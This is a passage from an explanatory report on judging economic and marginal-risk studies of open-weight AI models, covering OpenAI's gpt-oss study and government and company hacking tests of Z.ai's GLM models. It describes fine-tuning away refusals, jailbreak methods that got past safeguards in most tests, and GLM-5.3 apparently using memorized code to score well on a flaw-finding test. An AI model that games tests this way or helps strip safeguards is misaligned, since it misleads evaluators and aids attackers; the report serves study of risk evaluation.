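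Hermansen and Sandberg used literature reviews and conversations with experts. These methods can find good examples of how people use open models, but they can't separate the gains from open models from the gains from AI in general. Separating them would take at least two more numbers: the share of AI use that runs on open models, and the share of the benefit that users would lose if they had to switch to the next best option.

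If open models handle a third of AI use, and their users would lose a tenth of the benefit by switching to closed ones, then open models account for about $127 billion of the $3.8 trillion, or 3%. Both shares are guesses, and the second could be much higher for a hospital that can't legally send patients' records to an outside service. But a report on the value of open source AI should include at least a rough estimate of this kind, because without one its figure would be the same if no open model had ever existed.

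Other reports in the series have the same weakness. The Rio Times' *Open-Source A.I. Could Lift Latin America by $1 Trillion* covered one that Meta commissioned on Latin America. The headline credited open-source AI with the gain, but the article explained that the figure was for AI as a whole. The newspaper disclosed who had paid for the report and called the pairing of Meta and the Foundation "not accidental". The Linux Foundation's *The Value of Open Source AI for the Canadian Economy* (2026) highlights more than 35,000 new jobs and an average productivity gain of 8%, but attributes both to AI in general.

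The report on India comes closer to its subject, since it at least gives a figure about open source. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), 76% of Indian start-ups use open source AI. This figure raises the same questions as the 89%: whether "use" means running an open model or only having some free software in the system, and how the researchers found the start-ups. The Foundation also pointed out that AI hiring is growing faster in India than anywhere else, but Indian companies might be hiring just as quickly if they all used closed models.

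### Estimates from other researchers

Nagle and Yue compared prices and also estimated how much users could save by switching from closed models to open ones. MIT Sloan reported that open models handled only 20% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data. If users had switched wherever that made sense, average spending would have fallen by more than 70%, which they translated into savings of about $25 billion a year worldwide.

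The worldwide figure of $25 billion is much less certain than the price gap. MIT Sloan noted that OpenRouter accounts for about 1% of global spending on running AI models, and that the data covered May to September 2025. Nearly all of the figure therefore depends on assuming that the other 99% of the market behaves similarly. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models in minutes. A large insurer with a three-year contract and a negotiated discount may pay different prices and have good reasons not to switch.

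The estimate also treats models with similar test scores as substitutes. Some customers pay extra for reliable service, technical support or a promise of legal protection, so moving them to a cheaper model would not save them the whole difference in price. Others may not know that a cheaper model would meet their needs. The higher price is clearly a waste only in the second case, and price data can't show how common each case is. The $25 billion is best read as an upper limit on what users could have gained by switching in 2025.

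Nagle was the Linux Foundation's chief economist by the time MIT Sloan described this work, and a large unrealised saving suits the Foundation's argument for open models. But open models' 20% share is awkward for the Foundation. Developers sent the other four fifths of their work to closed models on a service where switching is easy, which shows how misleading the 89% figure was.

The share has since changed a great deal. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software markets, found in June 2026 that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could assign to an open or closed model. At least on OpenRouter, users have probably now realised some of the savings that Nagle and Yue considered unrealised. Tunguz also observed that use jumps after a new model comes out, so the share might be quite different a month earlier or later.

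Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, published its first *State of Open Source AI* report in 2026. The report combined a survey of more than 950 developers with Mozilla's own analysis. Mozilla concluded that open models had come within 3% of the best closed systems in performance, and that costs had fallen up to 50-fold in three years.

A gap in test scores that is small on average can be larger on the hardest tasks, for which companies are often willing to pay the most. "Up to 50 times" is the steepest fall in price over time. Closed models have also become much cheaper, so the figure doesn't mean that an open model costs a fiftieth as much as a closed one.

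Mozilla's figures on usage and revenue are more helpful because they allow a check on the price gap. Mozilla reported that open models account for about a third of AI usage but only 4% of revenue, so sellers earn about 92% less from each unit of open-model use than from each unit of closed-model use. That is close to the 87% price difference that Nagle and Yue found. The match is imperfect evidence because companies that run open models on their own machines pay no seller for each token, which lowers revenue without lowering the price. The two estimates may also rely on some of the same data, since few services publish how much people use each model.

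McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, funded their own survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. None of the three depends on selling an AI model, so their interest in the result is less obvious than Meta's. Their survey may still repeat the same mistakes, because McKinsey counted Llama as open source and senior developers may not see all the costs any more than respondents to the Meta-funded survey did. A study of companies' accounts before and after they switched models would do more than another survey of any size to settle whether open AI is cheaper.

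### From savings to net benefit

A saving for users is not automatically a gain for the economy. If companies spend $25 billion less on closed models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other sellers receive $25 billion less, so part of the saving is a transfer from sellers to users. The economy gains to the extent that open models do the same work with fewer chips and less electricity, or that lower prices let people do things with AI that they could not afford before.

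Users can download a model for free, but training it may have cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A government has to count training costs when deciding whether to subsidise a new model, but it can ignore them when deciding whether to allow the release of an existing one, because that money has already been spent.

Finally, none of the estimates described here subtracts harm. An open model that makes customer service cheaper for small businesses may also make it cheaper for fraudsters to write convincing messages. If it saved businesses $2 billion a year and enabled an extra $300 million of fraud, the net benefit would be $1.7 billion before counting the cost of training. Researchers may be unable to price every harm, and any price for a rare disaster would be close to a guess. They can still state that their figure is gross, so that readers don't assume it shows whether release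 is worthwhile.

Anyone who subtracts a harm from a benefit should also measure both from the same baseline. If they discount the harm from Meta's model because criminals could use a rival's open model instead, they should discount the benefit too, because businesses could also use the rival's model.

### Five checks for an economic study

1. **Definition.** Find out whether "open source AI" means models or any free software that companies use with AI, and whether it includes models with restrictive licences such as Llama's.
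2. **Population.** Look at who answered the survey, how the researchers recruited them and what rewards they offered. For market data, look for the share of the market covered.
3. **Alternative.** Work out what the authors assume users would have done without the model, then recalculate with a closed model or another open one.
4. **Measured or stated.** Separate prices and accounts from opinions. If the result is a percentage, check whether it is a share of people or of money.
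5. **Gross or net of harm.** See whether the authors subtracted the costs of training, running and misuse, or counted only the gains.

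## Checking a company study of marginal risk

Companies that release open-weight models usually estimate only the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The result therefore depends heavily on which tools the researchers choose as the baseline.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for such studies. They adapted it from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Applied to scam emails, the steps look like this:

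1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a foreign intelligence service are different threats.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Fraudsters were sending scam emails long before AI could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The evidence might be that more people lose money to emails written with the model, after the filters have done their work.
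5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, for example by improving the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four of the seven, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. Only the studies of voice-cloning scams and child sexual abuse material covered every step at least in part. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. If researchers never compared the model with a search engine, the model might add a lot of risk or none.

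They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find security holes in software, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the images had already hurt victims, and good defences were hard to find.

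A company that still cites the 2024 judgement about security holes is relying on outdated evidence about much weaker models. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown holes across every major operating system and browser. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap held, open models with skills similar to Mythos Preview's would have arrived between August and November 2026.

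Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Who wrote it

The paper has 25 authors. Its title page lists four who worked for companies: Joelle Pineau for Meta, Peter Cihon for GitHub, Yacine Jernite for Hugging Face and Victor Storchan for Mozilla AI. Two more came from EleutherAI, which develops open models, and one from the Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open-source software. Most of the others worked at universities. None listed an employer that sells closed models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

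This is better disclosure than in "A Path", which the same circle of researchers published seven months later without mentioning Pineau's job at Meta. But the earlier paper lists Percy Liang only under Stanford, although he co-founded Together AI, which the paper names as an example of a company that hosts open models. It acknowledges funding from Schmidt Futures (the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and a Stanford grant programme.

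The authors reached some conclusions their employers might not have liked. The finding on fake sexual images is bad for companies that release or host open image models, and the authors ask governments to fund risk research that is independent of developers. But they graded seven studies of risk and no studies of benefit, even though they conceded that the economic benefits were "largely undocumented". Some of them had also already formed a view on part of the question. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a 2023 post about their earlier work, called the evidence on biological and hacking risks overstated. A prior belief like this has nothing to do with money, but it could influence how strictly someone grades a study.

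Nine of the 25, with one new co-author, published the argument in the journal *Science* in October 2024. Their article, *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), argued that evidence of added risk from openness was limited, except for abusive images, and that several proposed rules would hurt developers of open models most. It grew out of a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) named two possible baselines, closed models and older technologies. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also adopted the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights.

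None of the four company employees co-wrote the *Science* article, and a library record of it lists only university affiliations. Such records leave out competing-interest statements, so readers have to check the article itself to see whether *Science* disclosed Liang's tie to Together AI.

### How the baseline decides the answer

In an invented example, people attempting a dangerous task succeed 10% of the time with web search, 14% with the open models already available and 15% with a new one.

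| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Added risk | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 50 |
| Existing open models | 14% | 15% | 1 point | 10 |

Both answers are correct, and the right baseline depends on the decision. A company considering one release can't recall the models that are already out, so its choice affects only the risk that the new release adds. A government writing a rule for all future releases is deciding about the whole series, so it needs to know how much risk the series has added compared with web search.

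The one-point answer becomes misleading when every company uses it. If five more models come out and each adds one point to the last, the success rate reaches 20%, double what it was with web search, yet each company could truthfully report that its model added only one point. The OpenAI researchers who tested gpt-oss gave the same warning in their paper and recommended that companies consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

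*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these two kinds of comparison pre-AI and post-AI, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research institute GovAI, finds that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, consider competitors' models when they judge their own. These companies may weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, so one careless release can lower the standard for everyone else. GovAI considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure, but treats the comparison with competitors as a newer and separate step.

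A strong baseline also makes an added risk much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 680 attempts with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 19,500 to have the same chance of detecting the one-point difference. With only 680 attempts per tool, they would miss the one-point difference more than nine times in ten, and could then honestly report "no significant increase over existing open models".

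*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline of existing tools. It proposes the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. This is a practical way to divide scarce testing time, but the standard shifts as closed models improve. A model well below the best closed models of late 2026 may be more dangerous than anything that existed in 2024.

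### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before August 2025, companies releasing open weights mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, they modified the larger gpt-oss model as they thought a capable attacker would. They assumed this attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

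The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking. They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), OpenAI's closed model o3 and, where scores were available, human experts.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
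|---|---|---|
| Existing open models | Usually the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on tests run with an outside group | Equal or worse |
| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | No expert scores |

Most of the biology gains came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The extra training in hacking hardly helped. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, none of the models completed any exercise unaided. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, and OpenAI released it. The machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 later accepted the study.

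OpenAI did not measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability of open models, so its conclusion depended on all the tested models performing poorly at hacking. Relying on this was reasonable in August 2025, but a company releasing a model today could not do the same.

The baseline for biology changed during the study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the researchers mainly used DeepSeek R1 at first, and added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when those came out. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI's own later tests showed that the two newer models had largely caught up. If OpenAI had finished the study before they came out, it would have had to report a larger added risk for the same model.

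OpenAI did not modify the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss or give them the same tools. The rivals would probably have done better if it had, so this choice makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which was against OpenAI's interest in releasing it. Other limits worked in OpenAI's favour. The researchers said their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also used written questions in place of laboratory work.

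People have read the same scores in opposite ways. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on one biology test, and takes this as a sign that open models are getting close to the most capable ones. OpenAI found it reassuring that gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which it had judged below its danger threshold. Both readings are fair, but OpenAI's study put a modified gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on the same test, and with differences this small, neither the order nor the exact gap means much.

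OpenAI's public summary was also simpler than the study. The researchers wrote that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". In a short version of the model card, OpenAI reported that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The statements are compatible only because of the word "significantly", which OpenAI did not define with a number.

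### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and the evaluator METR to review its method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and spent an hour asking the researchers questions. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test whose questions were not on the internet.

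OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it rejected. One was to stop using the ProtocolQA test when deciding whether a model was dangerous, because the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.

ProtocolQA mattered more than the other tests. According to METR (2025), it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. Without it, OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below the threshold. OpenAI may still have been right to keep the test, since finding faults in a procedure is a real obstacle for a novice, and o3 also fell short of experts on the new test. But a reader would want to know whether the company set this rule before it saw the scores.

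METR asked for clear criteria for what counts as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and later added that it had registered thresholds internally in advance. It did not show them to METR, so METR marked the request as only partly met. METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations and counted eight as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. The disputed one is probably this request.

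OpenAI gave the reviewers a narrow task. It would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also did not ask about attackers with more money than it had assumed, or about a biology start-up that might retrain the model for honest reasons and then publish the result.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared the thresholds discussion in the study's draft with that in the published version. METR reported the request and said its conclusions had not changed. OpenAI thus used its control over publication on the weakest point of its study, though METR was still able to publish its criticism of the secret thresholds.

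The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, criticised this kind of release decision for relying on a moving target and internal rules, without external oversight. The first two criticisms are right. The third is too strong if it means there was no outside review, but none of the reviewers could have stopped the release. The think tank added that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without comparable evaluations, so OpenAI disclosed more than they did.

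### A similar study from 2026

The closest American counterpart in 2026 comes from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, so it benefits when people customise open ones. The company asked whether the release would add "material" risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that it was unlikely to.

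It ran its own tests, commissioned a worst-case fine-tuning study like OpenAI's, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking, Apollo Research at whether the model might scheme against its users, Scale AI at general misuse, and Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable people.

Thinking Machines Lab improved on OpenAI's reasoning in one respect, by also considering whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use. It wrote that showing a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". A model that scores no higher than competing models can still add risk if it runs on cheaper hardware, or if it can process photographs and a competing model cannot. The company's conclusion still depends on the meaning of "material", as OpenAI's depended on the meaning of "significantly".

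### Who should have to prove it

The argument for using marginal risk in a release decision is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that would not have happened without it. If a would-be poisoner could get the same answers from a library book, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives everyone who would have used it for honest work.

Rules based on unfounded alarm can also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models can't monitor what people do with them, so a rule that made developers responsible for all later uses might be impossible to obey. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group that employed two of the framework's authors, told NTIA that broad regulation based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that others can block harm after a release, as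 when banks stop fraud or companies that make DNA to order refuse dangerous customers. This works best when a criminal has to deal with such a company, and less well against someone breaking into hospital computers that nobody has updated.

Critics mostly accept marginal risk as a measure but object to requiring proof of it before any new rule. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". They see this as part of a long history of industries asking for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They compare recent statements about AI with those of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

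The tobacco comparison shows that such an argument can be used to delay, but not that Casado was wrong or insincere. His baseline is less convenient for companies than OpenAI's. His baseline, existing computer systems, is closer to web search than to the latest open models, so in the invented example he would count five points of added risk where OpenAI would count one. His version favours companies on the burden of proof, because nothing changes until somebody else has measured the risk.

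Researchers may never get that measurement, even if the harm is real. In Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Bommasani said evidence is hard to collect because researchers don't know how malicious people behave, attackers' resources vary enormously, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. He considered the evidence of added harm comprehensive for abusive images and weaker for voice-cloning scams. For biological weapons, he said studies had generally found no statistically significant advantage over a search engine. He supports the marginal-risk approach, so his account of these obstacles is especially useful to its critics.

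The critics' argument also has a weakness. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences. But a year of wide use without a disaster is some evidence of safety, though not much about the next, more capable model. And if missing evidence always counted against release, no model could be released.

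People can agree about every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether to release it. Suppose that three months of testing would cost users $100 million in lost savings, and would prevent a $20 billion disaster if the model were capable of causing one. Testing is worth the wait if the chance that the model is capable of causing the disaster is above 0.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% would release the model now, and someone who puts it at 2% would wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that even for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, whether the benefits outweigh the added risk depends partly on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

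The critics' case is strongest for rules that would produce evidence. Companies hold much of the information needed to measure marginal risk, including their test results and records of misuse. Casper and colleagues argue that postponing transparency rules because the evidence is thin makes that evidence harder to get. Requiring companies to publish their tests does far less harm than a ban if the fear behind the rule proves unfounded, so it should need less proof.

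The two camps can work together on the science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 unsolved problems, and its co-authors include Bommasani and three other people who helped write the marginal-risk framework.

### Four checks for a marginal-risk study

1. Find the baseline and its date. Look for results against both web search and the best open models, and check whether the researchers gave the rival models the same tools and training. If they report no significant difference, find out how many attempts they made and how small a difference they could have detected.
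2. See what they did to the model before testing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. A test of the unmodified version therefore says little about determined attackers. Check how much money and skill the researchers assumed an attacker would have.
3. Ask what could change after release. Better software tools could make the same weights more dangerous, while stronger open models could make them less important. A careful study will say which changes would overturn its conclusion.
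4. Find out who chose the threshold, and when. If the company published it before testing, outsiders can check the verdict. If it kept the threshold secret, "below our threshold" is the company's opinion, but the scores may still be useful.

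## Comparing safety tests of one open model by its maker, a rival and governments

Readers of OpenAI's gpt-oss study had to judge it mostly from OpenAI's own account. They have more sources for judging two open-weight models from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai, its American competitor Anthropic and the governments of the United States, Britain and Japan each tested one or both models for hacking ability.

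Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. The tests cover finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs that turn a flaw into a working attack). Defenders also need both skills to find flaws and work out which ones are dangerous.

### The main tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed the first government test, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on the same model that month in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai published scores for its newer model, GLM-5.3, on a page of the same name. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) followed on 29 September and compared GLM-5.3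 with the company's Claude models. Anthropic's exploit counts below come from a table that Vonk (2026) compiled for *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the report.

| Evaluator | Model | Tasks | Compared with | Main result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 8 July | GLM-5.2 | Exploits for 41 known flaws; 285 hacking puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | About level with Opus 4.6, from February | Refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build exploits |
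| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks; simulated attacks on networks | Earlier closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models | Barely hindered the tests |
| Z.ai, 14 August | GLM-5.3 | 1,507 tasks on known flaws; two exploit tests | GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others | 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws | Described several protections but gave no scores for them |
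| Anthropic, 29 September | GLM-5.3 | 410 attempts to write exploits; 100 further tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 50 complete exploits, against 56 for Mythos Preview | Testers got past them 64% to 100% of the time |

CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

### One benchmark, three evaluators

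CAISI, Z.ai and Anthropic all used ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The model gets a flawed copy of V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to write the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI and Z.ai gave partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, while the Anthropic counts in Vonk's table include only complete exploits.

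Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, and CAISI, part of a US government that treats China as a competitor, got similar scores for the model. Z.ai reported 24.4%. CAISI had measured 21.4% five weeks earlier, on its own servers and with its own version of the test software. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because Z.ai combined everything the model achieved across three revisions of each task, which gives a higher score than averaging the three results.

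Anthropic's main result was predictable from CAISI's and Z.ai's scores. CAISI scored Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly in April, at 57.2%. Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, or 95% of that. The proportion drops to about 83% if Z.ai's method raised GLM-5.3's score as much as it apparently raised GLM-5.2's. In Anthropic's counts of complete exploits, the proportion was 89%. The match is rough because partial credit and complete exploits measure different things, but nothing in it suggests that Anthropic overstated the Chinese model's ability.

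The difference between 50 and 56 exploits is also very weak evidence of which model is better. If attempts were independent, two equally skilled models would differ by at least six successes about half the time.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had made the same claim in August.

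UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, at least on short tasks, using different tasks from CAISI. GLM-5.2 did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about where Opus 4.5 had. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers both results. It trusts the longer tests less because it has fewer of them, and it notes that its simulated networks have no defenders.

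Two research groups outside government and the AI companies reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranked it first among open-weight models. The security firm Irregular tested whether it could carry out 13 multi-stage attacks in simulated networks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones.

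### Both companies gain from a high score

Z.ai and Anthropic are rivals, but both benefit if Z.ai's model looks powerful, so their agreement about its ability is weaker evidence than it seems. Z.ai wants to impress customers and investors. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while CAISI put its stock-market value at $65 billion in July, so most of that value depends on what investors expect it to achieve. A high score doesn't always please them, however. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, KrASIA reported.

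Anthropic gains from a high score for a different reason. A free model that can hack almost as well as Mythos Preview supports the company's case for restricting such models and its prediction in April that these skills would spread. The result also hurts Anthropic by showing customers that a cheaper competitor is nearly as good at a task for which Anthropic is well known.

CAISI has mixed incentives, because a high score for a Chinese model strengthens the case for restrictions and a low score makes American developers look better. A company that hosts open models, such as Hugging Face, would have had a clearer reason to want a low score. A low score from CAISI or Anthropic would have been more surprising than the scores they published.

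Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and has accused others of "fear mongering" about them, is the closest to an opposing source. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) accepts that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview was in April. His admission is some evidence for the claim because it doesn't help his argument, but he relied on other people's measurements.

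### Why the 84.5% is weak evidence

Z.ai's best-known result for GLM-5.3 is its score of 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of an Anthropic model's 83.8%. The difference is about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran the test once on its own model, and a lead that small could easily disappear on a second run.

It is also unclear which model came second. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, called it Mythos 5, but Z.ai's page labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. If those safeguards interfered with the test, the score for Fable 5 understates what Mythos 5 can do.

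CyberGym covers known vulnerabilities. The consultancy noze argues in a blog post, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the test therefore doesn't measure the ability to find new ones. The post notes that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, human review of 759 crashes confirmed only nine vulnerabilities.

Another problem is that models may have memorized the code they are tested on. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the code. A model that has memorized the original program can look for what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were always there. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization could raise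 all models' scores on public code and still leave their ranking roughly right.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, well behind Anthropic's newest model at 78.0%. On a third test, ExploitGym, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 36. Z.ai's time limit took into account how fast each model produces text, and GLM-5.3 is nearly three times as fast. Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks in six hours, when it can produce about as much text as GLM-5.3 does in two. That reduces GLM-5.3's lead from 69 tasks to 35.

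### Different tests of safeguards

Z.ai and Anthropic have conflicting interests over safeguards, since Z.ai wants to look responsible and Anthropic wants to show that open models lack them. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Six weeks later, Fasano and colleagues said that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards.

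Both accounts could be accurate, because screening and monitoring work only on computers that Z.ai controls, and users can often train away the model's refusals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged this loss of control before publishing the weights.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 varied greatly with the type of request. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and commonly shared methods for getting around refusals seldom helped. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for exploits without stating any harmful purpose. Someone could fairly quote the first result to show that GLM-5.2 has working safeguards, or the second to show that it has none that matter. Many legitimate security researchers also make requests of the second kind, so refusing them all would make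 the model much less useful to defenders.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact and warned that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In later tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios, which supports Anthropic's view of the newer model.

Anthropic's range of 64% to 100% comes from simulated tests, so it does not measure how often real criminals succeed. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks never worked against safeguarded Claude models. That contrast reflects both how well each company trained its model to refuse and Anthropic's ability to put filters around Claude and close accounts. The lack of such controls would count against any open-weight model, including one from Meta. A reader would need results from the same test on other open-weight models to judge whether Z.ai was unusually careless.

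### The same results, different stories

Each evaluator combined its measurements with a story about what they mean.

| Evaluator | Measurement | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 is about level with the best closed models at finding known flaws and behind them at writing exploits | Defenders everywhere need an "open shield" |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6 | China's best open model "lags behind the U.S. frontier" |
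| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones | Defenders have a short time to prepare |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | Weak safeguards give malicious hackers much more power |

CAISI and UK AISI got similar results for GLM-5.2 but grouped the models differently. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, while UK AISI's compare open models with closed ones. Readers who see only CAISI's charts will probably take the results to be about competition between countries, and those who see only UK AISI's will take them to be about open release, though the scores are compatible with either interpretation.

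Anthropic mainly compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, although it had released the stronger Mythos 5 in June. Mythos Preview is a sensible choice for testing whether open models have reached a level that Anthropic once considered too dangerous to release. A company that wanted to reassure people could just as truthfully have cited Z.ai's figures, which show that GLM-5.3 scored 30% lower than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

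A writer can also make the same model sound more or less capable by choosing what to count, so readers need to know what a percentage is based on. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% with partial credit. Anthropic had reported complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, counting a flaw if the model succeeded at least once in either of two versions of the test. Counting attempts instead of flaws gives 56 successes in 410, or 14%.

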